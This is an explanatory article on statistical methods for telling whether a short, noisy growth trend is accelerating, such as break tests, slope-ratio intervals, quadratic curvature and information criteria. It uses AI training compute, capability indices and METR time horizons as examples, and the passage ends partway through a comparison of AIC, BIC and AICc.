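# Testing whether a short, noisy trend is accelerating: methods, and their limits for AI compute and capability

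## What acceleration means, and an example series

A trend accelerates when its growth rate rises over time. Acceleration is hard to detect when a series is short and noisy, as are most series used to track progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Record-setting models arrive a few times a year, estimates of their size or skill are rough, and a whole phase of the technology may yield only ten or a dozen data points.

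The question arises when a few new points lie above the line that fitted the old ones. Growth may have sped up, or the new points may be scatter, and at first the two look the same. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, faced this question when it first estimated how fast the length of task that AI models can complete was growing. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR put the doubling time at 7 months and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every 3 to 5 months. That note rested on only six data points, too few to settle the matter. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time on later data at about 3.5 months, so the hint looks right in hindsight, but METR had changed its set of tasks by then, and the post says the choice of tasks could explain the result.

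Three AI series recur below. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that summarises results on many benchmarks, according to the *FAQ* of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

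### Slope, orders of magnitude and doubling times

Training compute grows by multiplication, so analysts plot its logarithm. On a base-10 log scale one unit is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM), and a quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year follows a straight line. The slope of the line is the growth rate in OOM a year. For a quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year:

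slope = log10(*g*)

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 / slope

The 0.301 is log10 of 2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. Log10 of 5 is 0.70, so the slope is 0.7 OOM a year and the doubling time is 3.61 / 0.70, or 5.2 months. The table's rows on chips and training compute use Epoch AI's growth rates, and its rows on time horizons use those in *METR Time Horizons*.

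| Growth per year | Slope (OOM a year) | Doubling time | Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 times | 0.17 | 1.7 years | AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 |
| 2.5 times | 0.40 | 9 months | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter |
| 3.3 times | 0.52 | 7 months | Time horizon, METR's first estimate |
| 5 times | 0.70 | 5.2 months | Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 |
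| 10 times | 1.0 | 3.6 months | Time horizon, recent models (rounded) |

Changing the unit multiplies every value by the same constant. On the log scale, this shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so compute can be expressed relative to an arbitrary reference.

### Acceleration depends on the scale

Acceleration means an increase in slope over time. For compute, on its log scale, that is growth faster than a steady exponential.

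A definition of acceleration has to specify the scale. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of exactly 5 each year has the values 1, 5, 25 and 125. Its yearly gains are 4, 20 and 100, so it accelerates in raw units. Its base-10 logarithms are 0, 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, which rise at a constant rate, so it does not accelerate on a log scale. A claim such as "compute grew more last year than in all previous years together" is true of any quantity that grows by a constant factor of more than 2 each year, so it is not evidence of acceleration on a log scale, which is the sense that matters here.

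The ECI needs no logarithm, because Epoch AI treats a gain of ten points as equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions dictate even the spacing. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 10 ECI points a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles twice a year. The same progress is a straight line in ECI points and in the logarithm of the horizon, but a steeply rising curve in hours. An upward curve in the logarithm of the horizon is a much stronger claim. If that curve is exponential, growth in hours is doubly exponential.

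The slope ratio measures the size of an acceleration. It is the slope after some date divided by the slope before it, not a ratio of growth factors. Between METR's first estimate and the later one, the yearly growth factor of the time horizon tripled, from 3.3 to about 10, but the slope rose from 0.52 to about 1.0 OOM a year, a ratio of about 2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a 40% acceleration for the same measure from October 2024, a ratio of 1.4, so the result evidently depends a good deal on the choice of data and dates. The ratio is below 1 when growth slows. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew by a factor of roughly 6 in 2023 and about 2.5 a year since 2024, so the slope fell from 0.78 to 0.40 OOM a year, a ratio of about 0.5.

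Acceleration is hard to judge by eye. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plotted the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on a log chart. The line looks nearly straight, but revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the part of 2026 for which Todd had data. The corresponding slopes are 0.51, 0.67 and 0.90 in log10 units per year. Todd attributes the rise to a change in the mixture: OpenAI's revenue was growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's 10 times, and Anthropic's share of the total was increasing. The sum of two steady exponentials with different growth rates always curves upward on a log scale, even though neither accelerates, so anyone who reports an acceleration in a total still needs to check whether any of its components sped up.

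### A jump, a change of slope, or a curve

Even a series that has clearly departed from its old trend line may have done so in more than one way. The table gives three invented, noise-free examples on a log scale, in orders of magnitude (OOM).

| Shape | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump just after year 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
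| Lasting change of slope at year 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Continuous curvature | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.4 |

With the jump, the series gains 0.8 OOM at once and then returns to its old slope of 0.5 OOM a year. With the change of slope, growth rises from 0.5 to 0.9 OOM a year and stays there. With curvature, the slope starts at 0.3 OOM a year and rises steadily by 0.2 each year, so no single date marks the acceleration.

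The three histories have the same values at years 0, 2 and 4. Up to year 4, the change of slope and the curve never differ by more than 0.1 OOM, a gap that modest scatter would hide, and only the value at year 3 distinguishes the jump from the other two. By year 6, the curve is 1.6 OOM above the jump, a factor of 40. The shapes are therefore hardest to tell apart when people most want to extrapolate them. Only the change of slope and the curve are accelerations, because the slope after a one-off jump is the same as before it.

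The ECI shows the problem in real data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well they predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best description was two separate lines, one for reasoning models (models that produce a chain of working before they answer) and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upward did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the line for reasoning models begins at 137.3 points in September 2024, when the other line was at 132.7. The gap of 4.6 points equals about nine months of growth at the older rate of 6 points a year. A method that forces the two lines to meet cannot represent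 this gap and will turn some of it into extra slope.

### The example series

The tests are easier to compare when they are all run on the same small data set. The series below is invented, with one value every half-year over four years. Each value is the log10 of training compute relative to a fixed reference, so 0.2 means about 1.6 times the reference and 3.3 means about 2,000 times.

| Year | Value | Straight-line fit | Miss |
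|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.13 | +0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.62 | +0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.99 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.37 | −0.07 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.74 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.12 | +0.08 |
| 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.49 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.87 | +0.43 |

The line is fitted by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals (the vertical distances from the points to the line). Its slope is 0.75 OOM a year, which means growth of 5.6 times a year and a doubling time of 4.8 months. The squared residuals add up to 0.60. Dividing by seven (nine points minus the two numbers that define a line) and taking the square root gives residual noise of 0.29 OOM, so a typical point is above or below the line by a factor of about two.

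The points lie above the line at the two ends, where the gaps are largest, and mostly below it in between. Fitting a straight line to an upward curve leaves this pattern, but random scatter in nine points can also produce it. The line accounts for 93% of the variation in the values, but this is not evidence of steady growth, because any series that climbs this steeply will give a high percentage whether or not it curves.

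The fit depends heavily on the last value. Without it, the slope drops to 0.66 OOM a year, or growth of 4.5 times a year, and the line through the remaining eight points reaches only 2.60 at year 4. The actual value is 3.3, which is 0.70 OOM, or a factor of five, higher. The tests below all use these nine values and give conflicting results on whether the series accelerates.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

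The null hypothesis is the default explanation that a test is meant to rule out. Here it is steady exponential growth plus scatter. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data that depart from it at least as much as the observed data do.

In the example series, the first eight points scatter around their fitted line by 0.22 OOM. The standard error of a prediction for year 4 is larger, at 0.28 OOM, because the line becomes less certain beyond the data. The ninth and last point is 2.45 standard errors above that prediction. If growth were steady and the scatter independent and normally distributed, a miss at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in twenty, so the p-value is 0.05. Because the calculation assumes steady growth, it cannot give the probability that growth is steady, so the p-value does not imply a 95% probability that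 growth has sped up. The p-value also overstates the evidence for acceleration if the analyst chose to test the ninth point because it looked high.

By convention, analysts treat a p-value below 0.05 as a positive result. This sets the false positive rate, which is how often the test finds an acceleration when there is none, at 5%. The rate is only accurate if the test's assumptions hold, and one of them, independent scatter, is doubtful for AI series. It also applies to each test separately, so someone who checks ten unrelated series, all growing steadily, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false acceleration.

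A test's power is how often it detects an acceleration of a given size when there is one. Power rises with the size of the acceleration and the number of data points, and falls as noise grows. A negative result from a test with low power is weak evidence against acceleration. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI warned that the power to detect a break was limited.

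A confidence interval gives a range of values for the slope rather than a yes-or-no answer. If the procedure for building a 95% interval were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true slope. For the example series, the interval is wide, running from 0.57 to 0.93 OOM a year, or growth of 3.7 to 8.5 times a year. Real series with more points give narrower intervals. Epoch AI estimates growth of 5 times a year for frontier language models, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. For 428 notable models of all kinds published since 2010, it estimates 4.7 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Each of these intervals assumes that one line fits the whole period, so even when a narrow interval shows that the average slope is well known, the slope may have changed during that period.

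Textbook formulas for such intervals assume that the noise has a particular form. The bootstrap relies less on that assumption. The analyst makes many artificial data sets by drawing at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, refits the trend to each, and uses the spread of the resulting slopes as the uncertainty. Epoch AI refits its ECI trends in 500 such samples and uses the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the slopes as its 90% interval. A series as short as the example gives the method little data to sample. One common version reshuffles the misses around the fitted line, and nine points give only nine misses, so no artificial sample can contain a kind of outlier that did not occur in the data.

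## Comparing slopes and their confidence intervals

A simple test for acceleration is to fit one line to the points before a chosen date and another to the points after it, then check whether the slopes differ by more than noise would explain. The test is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data.

### A break at a date fixed in advance

The standard version is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (Chow, 1960) addresses how to test whether new observations belong to the same line as earlier ones. With one new observation, the analyst checks whether it falls inside the prediction interval of the old line, as in the earlier check of the example's ninth point against the line through the first eight. With more new observations than the line has coefficients, the analyst can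 fit a second line to them and compare the two.

The comparison uses the squared residuals. Let S1 be their sum when one line runs through all the points, and S2 their total when each period has its own line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so S2 is never larger than S1. The test statistic measures whether the improvement is more than the extra coefficients would produce by chance:

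F = [(S1 − S2) / *k*] / [S2 / (*n* − *m*)]

Here *n* is the number of points, *m* is the number of coefficients in the two-line model, and *k* is the number of coefficients that may change at the break. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) distinguishes a full break, in which every coefficient may change, from a partial break, in which some stay fixed. For a trend line, a full break allows both a jump and a change in slope, so a positive result does not by itself show an acceleration.

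Hansen (1992) lists three essentially equivalent ways to do the same calculation: comparing the estimates from the two periods, comparing the estimates from one period with those from the whole sample, or adding terms to a single regression that let the intercept and slope differ in one period and testing whether those terms are zero.

With year 2, the midpoint, as the date fixed in advance, the example series splits into two groups of four once the middle value is left out. The test for a full break compares one line through all eight points, which has a sum of squared residuals of 0.60, with two separate lines, which reduce the sum to 0.27. F is then 2.5, with 2 and 4 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.20. Comparing only the slopes, 0.44 and 1.16 OOM a year, gives a difference of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.09. The lines show little sign of a jump at year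 2, where the first reaches 1.00 and the second starts from 0.85.

If the analyst is willing to rule out a jump, the lines can be made to meet at the midpoint. The model is then

*y* = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·max(0, *t* − 2)

where *b* is the slope before year 2 and *c* is the change of slope. This fit uses all nine values and needs only three coefficients, against four for separate lines. The table also includes the two fits that put the middle value in one half or the other.

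| Fit | Slope before | Slope after | Change (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lines, middle value left out | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.72 (−0.19 to 1.63) | 0.09 |
| Separate lines, middle value in first half | 0.56 | 1.16 | 0.60 (−0.09 to 1.29) | 0.08 |
| Separate lines, middle value in second half | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.54 (−0.20 to 1.28) | 0.12 |
| Lines joined at year 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.51 (−0.10 to 1.11) | 0.09 |

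The joined lines have a slope ratio of 2.0, with growth rising from about 3 times a year to 10 times a year. However, the confidence interval for the change in slope includes zero, and the nine points are equally compatible with no change and with a tripled slope. Including the middle value lowers the estimated change from 0.72 to 0.51. Joined lines through the other eight points also give 0.72, so the drop comes from the middle value rather than from joining the lines.

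The p-value for the joined lines, 0.086, is close enough to the threshold that some common shortcuts would reverse the result. Using the normal distribution, which is suitable for large samples, instead of the t distribution with six degrees of freedom would give 0.04. A one-sided test, which counts only increases in slope as evidence, would also give 0.04. The one-sided test is legitimate if the analyst decided before seeing the data that a slowdown was of no interest, but that is hard for a reader to verify.

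The noise also has to meet the formula's assumptions. In *Structural Breaks*, Hansen notes that the F test assumes equal scatter before and after the date, and prefers the Wald test, which can allow the scatter to differ. But the usual theory for both tests requires many observations on each side of the date. The Chow test can handle a break near the end of a series, where the second period is short, but only if the noise is normally distributed, which is hard to check with four points.

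### Why overlapping intervals do not show equal slopes

Charts of growth rates often show a confidence interval around each slope. Two slopes can differ significantly even if these intervals overlap. *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001) showed that, for independent estimates, intervals that don't overlap always imply a significant difference, but that judging by overlap misses real differences more often than the standard test does.

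Two slopes can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each slope has a standard error of *s*. Each interval extends 1.96*s* either side of its slope, so the intervals separate only when the slopes are 3.92*s* apart. But the standard error of the difference is the square root of *s*² + *s*², or 1.41*s*, so a difference of 1.96 × 1.41*s* = 2.77*s* is significant at the 5% level. When the slopes are between 2.77*s* and 3.92*s* apart, the intervals overlap but the difference is significant.

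When two 95% intervals just stop overlapping, the difference between the estimates is 3.92 / 1.41 = 2.77 times its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. Requiring a gap between the intervals is therefore much stricter than a 5% test. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of diversity measures, support this. In a typical case where both samples came from the same population, the 95% intervals overlapped 99.46% of the time, so the rule gave a false positive in about 0.5% of cases. Intervals of 84% came closest to reproducing a 5% test. For reading charts, *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives the rule that the p-value is about 0.05 when two 95% intervals overlap by half the length of one arm (the distance from the estimate to the end of its interval).

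The comparisons above assume independent estimates, but the slopes of two joined lines are not independent because the lines share the point where they meet. If noise pushes that point up, the first line becomes steeper and the second flatter. The slope errors therefore tend to go in opposite directions, which makes the difference more uncertain than the usual formula gives. In the example series, each of the two joined slopes has a standard error of 0.14. Combining them as if they were independent gives a standard error of 0.20 for the change and a p-value of 0.04. The correct standard error is 0.25, which gives the p-value of 0.09 in the table.

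The difference should therefore have its own interval. The analyst can easily get one with the bootstrap by computing both slopes in each resampled data set and subtracting one from the other, which preserves any correlation between their errors. Epoch AI did this when it compared two estimates of the growth of training compute made from overlapping sets of models. The direct estimate was growth of 4.17× a year. The other, 4.27× a year, came from multiplying hardware speed, hardware quantity and training time. Across 500 resamples, the difference had a 90% interval of −0.4 to 0.7, so Epoch AI found no significant difference.

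### Why a slope change is harder to measure than a slope

The interval in the example series is wide because of the geometry of fitting lines, not because of bad luck. A short derivation shows how much harder the problem becomes when the slope may change.

Take *n* evenly spaced points over a span of *T* years, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The standard error of a fitted slope is σ divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances of the dates from their mean. For evenly spaced dates, this sum is approximately *nT*²/12. Since the square root of 12 is 3.46,

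standard error of one overall slope = 3.46σ / (*T*√*n*)

Now split the series at its midpoint. Each half has *n*/2 points over *T*/2 years. Halving the span doubles the standard error, and halving the number of points multiplies it by another 1.41, so each half has a slope 2.83 times as uncertain as the overall slope. Subtracting one independent slope from another adds a further factor of 1.41:

standard error of a slope change at the midpoint = 13.9σ / (*T*√*n*)

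The change in slope is four times as uncertain as the overall slope. Joining the lines at the midpoint doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the formula for it stays the same, but it does make the estimate of each slope more precise.

For the joined fit in the example series, the residual noise is 0.24 OOM, the span is 4 years and there are 9 points. The formula gives 13.9 × 0.24 / (4 × 3) = 0.28. The exact value is 0.25, so the approximation is slightly too high for a series this short.

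The standard error falls with the square root of the number of points, so it takes 16 times as many points over the same span to measure the change in slope as precisely as the overall slope. The example series would need 144 points instead of nine. Waiting is more efficient, because a longer series has more points and a wider span. At two points a year, the series would have to run for about 10 years instead of 4, with the break still in the middle.

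But a recent acceleration, by definition, is not in the middle. If the date lies a fraction *f* of the way through the series, the standard error of the change for joined lines is approximately

1.73σ / (*T*√*n* × [*f*(1 − *f*)]^1.5)

With *f* at 0.5, this is the same 13.9 as before. With *f* at 0.8, it is 27, so moving the break from the midpoint to four-fifths of the way through the data roughly doubles the standard error. Fitting separate lines raises it to 39, because the second line is then estimated from only a fifth of the data and isn't constrained to meet the first. An analyst who wants to know whether last year was different has to estimate a change near the end of the series, where the data are least informative about it.

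### Confidence intervals for a slope ratio

A slope ratio is easier to interpret than a difference in orders of magnitude per year, and METR has used one to describe progress inside Anthropic. But ratios have awkward statistical properties because they grow without limit as the denominator approaches zero (Franz 2007, *Ratios*). If the denominator has normally distributed noise, the ratio has no defined mean or variance, because even rare denominator values very close to zero produce enormous ratios.

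In milder cases the interval for the ratio is lopsided. The joined slopes in the example series are 0.50 and 1.00, which gives a ratio of 2.0. The ratio would be 2.8 if the true earlier slope were one standard error lower, at 0.36, but 1.6 if it were one standard error higher, at 0.64. A symmetric interval around 2.0 is therefore misleading.

Fieller's method avoids the problem by never computing the distribution of the ratio. It tests each candidate ratio *r* in turn. If *r* is the true ratio, then the later slope minus *r* times the earlier slope should be zero apart from noise, and that quantity is a plain difference with a well-behaved standard error. With *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the earlier and later slopes, *v*₁ and *v*₂ for their squared standard errors, and *w* for their covariance (a measure of how far their errors move together), the test statistic is

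(*b*₂ − *r*·*b*₁) / √(*v*₂ − 2*r*·*w* + *r*²·*v*₁)

The interval contains every *r* for which this statistic lies within the usual 95% limits, ±2.45 for six degrees of freedom. In the example, ratios of 1 and 4 give 2.05 and −1.5, so both are in the interval. A ratio of 10 gives −2.7 and is excluded. The full interval runs from 0.88 to 7.6. A ratio of 1 means no change of slope, so Fieller's interval includes 1 exactly when the test for a slope change finds no significant change at the same level.

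| Method, applied to the joined lines | 95% interval for the slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Fieller's method | 0.88 to 7.6 |
| Fieller's method, wrongly treating the slopes as independent | 1.04 to 6.5 |
| Symmetric approximation | 0.16 to 3.9 |
| Earlier slope treated as exactly known | 1.3 to 2.7 |

The symmetric approximation treats the ratio as linear near the estimate. Franz considers it acceptable when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator's value. In this example the standard error is 28% of the denominator, which meets that condition, but with nine points the approximation still gives an upper limit about half of Fieller's.

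The last row of the table gives the wrong answer, that growth has certainly sped up, because it ignores the uncertainty in the earlier slope. Franz calls this the zero-variance method and advises against it. People use it whenever they divide a new growth rate by an established one and report only the new rate's uncertainty.

In Franz's simulations, a standard bootstrap of the ratio worked well when the denominator was clearly different from zero and failed when it was not. Hwang's modified version resamples Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio, then solves for the interval as Fieller's method does. It performed as well as Fieller's method in large enough samples and handles skewed noise better. With fewer than 15 observations, all of the bootstrap methods gave intervals that were slightly too narrow. In very short series, some resamples don't determine a slope at all, since one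 in 64 resamples of four points consists of the same point four times.

### When the earlier slope is near zero

Fieller's interval has no upper limit when the earlier slope is not significantly different from zero, as with the separate lines in the example series. The earlier slope is 0.44 with a standard error of 0.23, so with four degrees of freedom its confidence interval includes zero. The estimated ratio is 1.16 / 0.44 = 2.6, but Fieller's interval contains every ratio above 0.79 and every ratio below −5.5. It includes negative ratios because the earlier slope may have been slightly below zero.

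Franz argues that an unbounded interval accurately describes what the data can show, even though it looks like a failure of the method. If the earlier slope may be arbitrarily close to zero, the ratio may be arbitrarily large. Gleser and Hwang proved that any method that always returns a finite interval for a ratio can fall short of its stated confidence level by any amount. Reporting the ratio only when its interval is finite has the same effect.

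Fieller's limits grow abruptly near this state. In one published data set that Franz reanalysed, the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method gave one below 10. When the earlier slope is this uncertain, it makes more sense to report the change in slope, which has no denominator. For the separate lines, the change is 0.72 OOM a year, with a wide but finite interval from −0.19 to 1.63.

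### Choosing the date after seeing the data

Every p-value so far assumes that year 2 was chosen as the break date before anyone looked at the series. If the analyst instead plots the points and tests for a break where they seem to bend, the calculation no longer applies. Random scatter nearly always makes some date look like a bend. The Chow test gives the chance that scatter alone would produce a large difference at one given date, but the analyst has in effect picked the most striking of many dates.

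In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) measured how often a test finds a false break in trend when the break date is chosen from the data. Several economists believed that the growth trend of the US economy had changed after the Second World War. Christiano took two models of US output with no break, generated 1,000 artificial series of 158 quarters from each, and tested every series at the date that gave the largest F statistic. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% found a break in 98% of the series from one model and in practically all of those from the other. Some of these false positives occurred because the textbook critical values were too low for such data even at a fixed date. With that corrected, the false positive rate was still 65 to 72%.

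Even when Christiano narrowed the search to dates from 1973 to 1978, the corrected test gave false positives in 17 to 20% of the series. In the real data, the strongest candidate was a break in early 1950. Its p-value was about 0.005 assuming the date was chosen independently of the data, but more than 0.4 after accounting for the search.

Using the date of a well-known event does not fully solve this problem either, because the event may itself have been chosen from the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists believed it had slowed growth in many countries because they had seen growth slow afterwards, so the choice of 1974 already depended on the data. The release of the first reasoning models in September 2024 may be a similar case for AI capabilities. That date is fair if the analyst predicted in advance that such models would change the trend, but doubtful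 if they chose it because scores rose faster afterwards.

Choosing an arbitrary date, such as the midpoint, keeps the test valid, but as Hansen points out, the test will often have low power because the real change may have happened at another date. An analyst who already suspects a particular date can hold it fixed, wait for new data, and test whether the slope in the new data alone differs from the slope before that date. Or the analyst can search all the dates and use critical values large enough to allow for the search. In Christiano's case, this raised the F statistic needed for significance at the 5% level from the textbook 3.1 to 10.2.

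## Testing for curvature with a quadratic term

An analyst who has no particular break date in mind can fit one smooth curve to the whole series and test whether it bends upward. The usual choice is a quadratic:

*y* = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·*t*²

The slope of this curve at time *t* is *b* + 2*c*·*t*, so it changes by 2*c* each year. This change is the acceleration, which for compute is measured in OOM per year per year. When *c* is zero the curve is a straight line, so a test of *c* = 0 is a test of steady exponential growth.

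### Centring and the t-test

If *t* is zero at the first observation, *b* is the slope at the start of the series. The data determine that slope poorly, because a flat start with strong curvature fits almost as well as a steeper start with less. In the example series, *b* is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.21, and its error has a correlation of −0.96 with the error in *c*. Subtracting the mean date, year 2, from every *t* turns *b* into the slope at the midpoint, which is 0.75 with a standard error of 0.06. With evenly spaced dates, the errors in *b* and *c* are then uncorrelated. This centring makes *b* easier to interpret but doesn't change *c*, its standard error or its p-value.

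The test divides *c* by its standard error and compares the result with a t distribution with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom, since the curve has three coefficients. For the example series, *c* is 0.126 with a standard error of 0.051. The ratio is 2.48, just above the threshold of 2.45 for six degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.048. The acceleration is 0.25 OOM per year per year, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.50. On the fitted curve, growth rises from 1.8 times a year at the start to 18 times a year at the end.

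This p-value is two-sided. If the analyst chose a one-sided test before seeing the data, the threshold falls to 1.94 and the p-value halves to 0.024.

### How precisely the data determine the curvature

The precision of *c* depends on how much the squared distance from the midpoint varies between observations. Call the distance *u*. For *n* dates spread evenly over *T* years, the average of *u*² is *T*²/12 and the average of *u*⁴ is *T*⁴/80, so the variance of *u*² is *T*⁴/80 − *T*⁴/144 = *T*⁴/180. With independent noise of standard deviation σ, this gives

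variance of *c* = 180σ² / (*nT*⁴)

standard error of *c* = 13.4σ / (*T*²√*n*)

Particle physicists have the same problem when they use a few evenly spaced detector layers to estimate how sharply a charged particle's path curves. *An extension of the Gluckstern formulas for multiple scattering* (Drasal and Riegler, 2018) gives the exact formula, which approaches the one above as the number of points grows. For nine points, the approximate formula above overstates the standard error by 23%.

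The span matters far more than the number of points. Doubling the number of points over the same span divides the standard error of the quadratic coefficient by 1.4, while observing for twice as long at the same rate divides it by 5.7.

The midpoint slope comparison is nearly as precise as the quadratic test. If growth follows a quadratic, the average slope is higher in the second half than in the first by *cT*, which is 2*c* times the distance between the centres of the halves, *T*/2. The standard error of *cT* is 13.4σ / (*T*√*n*), against 13.9σ / (*T*√*n*) for a slope change at the midpoint. The two tests also detect almost the same pattern, since a bend at the midpoint and a parabola have a correlation of 0.97 when dates are evenly spaced.

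In the example series, *cT* is 0.50 OOM a year, and the lines joined at year 2 gave a change of 0.51. The p-values are 0.048 for the quadratic and 0.086 for the joined lines. They fall on opposite sides of 0.05 because the parabola passes slightly closer to these nine points. An analyst who ran both tests and reported only the quadratic would be treating a small difference in fit as a finding.

### The leverage of the end points

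The estimate of *c* is a weighted sum of the observed values. In the example series, the first and last values have weights of +0.12, their neighbours have weights of +0.03, and the rest have negative weights, reaching −0.09 in the middle. The two end points account for 57% of the sum of squares that determines the precision of *c*. Leaving out one point at a time shows their influence on the estimate.

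| Data used | Acceleration 2*c* | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine points | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| Without the last point | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Without the first point | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Without the middle point | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Without the last point, the estimated acceleration falls by 40% and the p-value rises to 0.31. The standard error also rises, partly because the series is half a year shorter. If the last point is kept but its true value is 0.1 OOM lower (about 20% less compute), the p-value is 0.058.

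The evidence for curvature comes largely from the high final value, which had a p-value of 0.05 when compared with the line through the first eight points. The two results therefore do not independently confirm each other. The final value may still be correct, and this overlap is not a reason to discard it. Epoch AI made a similar check when it compared eight curves, dropping single observations to see whether a different curve would then rank best.

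Research on global temperature shows how much the last few observations can affect a test for acceleration, even in a much longer series. Vera-Valdés (2026) reports in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* that one team found no detectable surge in warming using data to 2023, while Foster and Rahmstorf found acceleration with over 98% confidence using data to 2024. Both 2023 and 2024 were exceptionally warm. Vera-Valdés attributes part of the disagreement to the new data and part to differences between the tests.

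Repeating the test each time a new value arrives also raises the chance of mistaking scatter at the end of the series for a bend. Vera-Valdés tested for curvature in 432 successive versions of the temperature record, each a month longer than the last, in five data sets. Acceleration remained significant in three of the five after a correction for the repeated tests, but it became detectable six to seven and a half years later than the uncorrected p-values implied.

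### Why a quadratic should not be extrapolated

A quadratic is often adequate for detecting a bend, but it poorly estimates where the series is going. Foster and Rahmstorf, whom Vera-Valdés quotes, considered it a good test for acceleration but a poor estimate even of the present warming rate. In the example series, the fitted slope at year 4 is 1.25 OOM a year, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.77, so current growth could be anywhere from 5.5 to 59 times a year.

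Uncertainty grows quickly beyond the data. With many evenly spaced points, the formulas of Drasal and Riegler give a fitted parabola 1.5 times the standard error of a fitted line at the last observation, and 5.6 times the line's standard error one full series length later. For the example series, that later point is year 8, where the fitted parabola has a value of 10.2 and a 95% interval from 5.8 to 14.5. On the original scale, the ends of this interval differ by a factor of about 500 million, even assuming that the true trend is a parabola.

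A parabola also has a turning point. The parabola fitted to the example series reaches its minimum about a year before the first observation, which implies that compute was shrinking before then.

### Choosing between a line and a curve with AIC, BIC and AICc

An analyst can also compare a line and a curve with an information criterion, which rewards closeness of fit and penalises extra parameters. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

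AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of estimated parameters and *L* is the likelihood, the probability density of the observed data under the fitted model. Lower scores are better. With independent, normally distributed noise, −2 ln *L* equals *n* times the logarithm of the sum of squared residuals, plus a constant that is the same for every model.

For the example series, the quadratic reduces the sum of squared residuals from 0.60 to 0.30. The gain in fit is 9 × ln(0.6025 / 0.2970) = 6.4. The penalty for the extra coefficient is 2 under AIC and ln 9, or 2.2, under BIC. The quadratic therefore scores better than the straight line by 4.4 on AIC and 4.2 on BIC.

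Both penalties rest on large-sample theory. Hurvich and Tsai (1989), in *Regression and time series model selection in small samples*, derived a correction to AIC for samples that are small or in which the fitted parameters are a sizeable fraction of the number of observations. The corrected criterion, AICc, has the following form in Soch (2022), *Definition: Corrected Akaike information criterion*:

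AICc = AIC + (2*k*² + 2*k*) / (*n* − *k* − 1)

The noise variance counts as a parameter, so *k* is 3 for the line and 4 for the quadratic. With nine points, the correction adds 4.8 to the line's score and 10 to the curve's. The total penalty for the extra coefficient is 7.2, which exceeds the gain of 6.4, so the straight line has the lower AICc, by 0.8. Failing to count the noise variance would reverse the result, making the curve's AICc lower by 1.6.

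The next table gives the improvement in fit that each criterion requires before it prefers the quadratic to the line.

| Number of points | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

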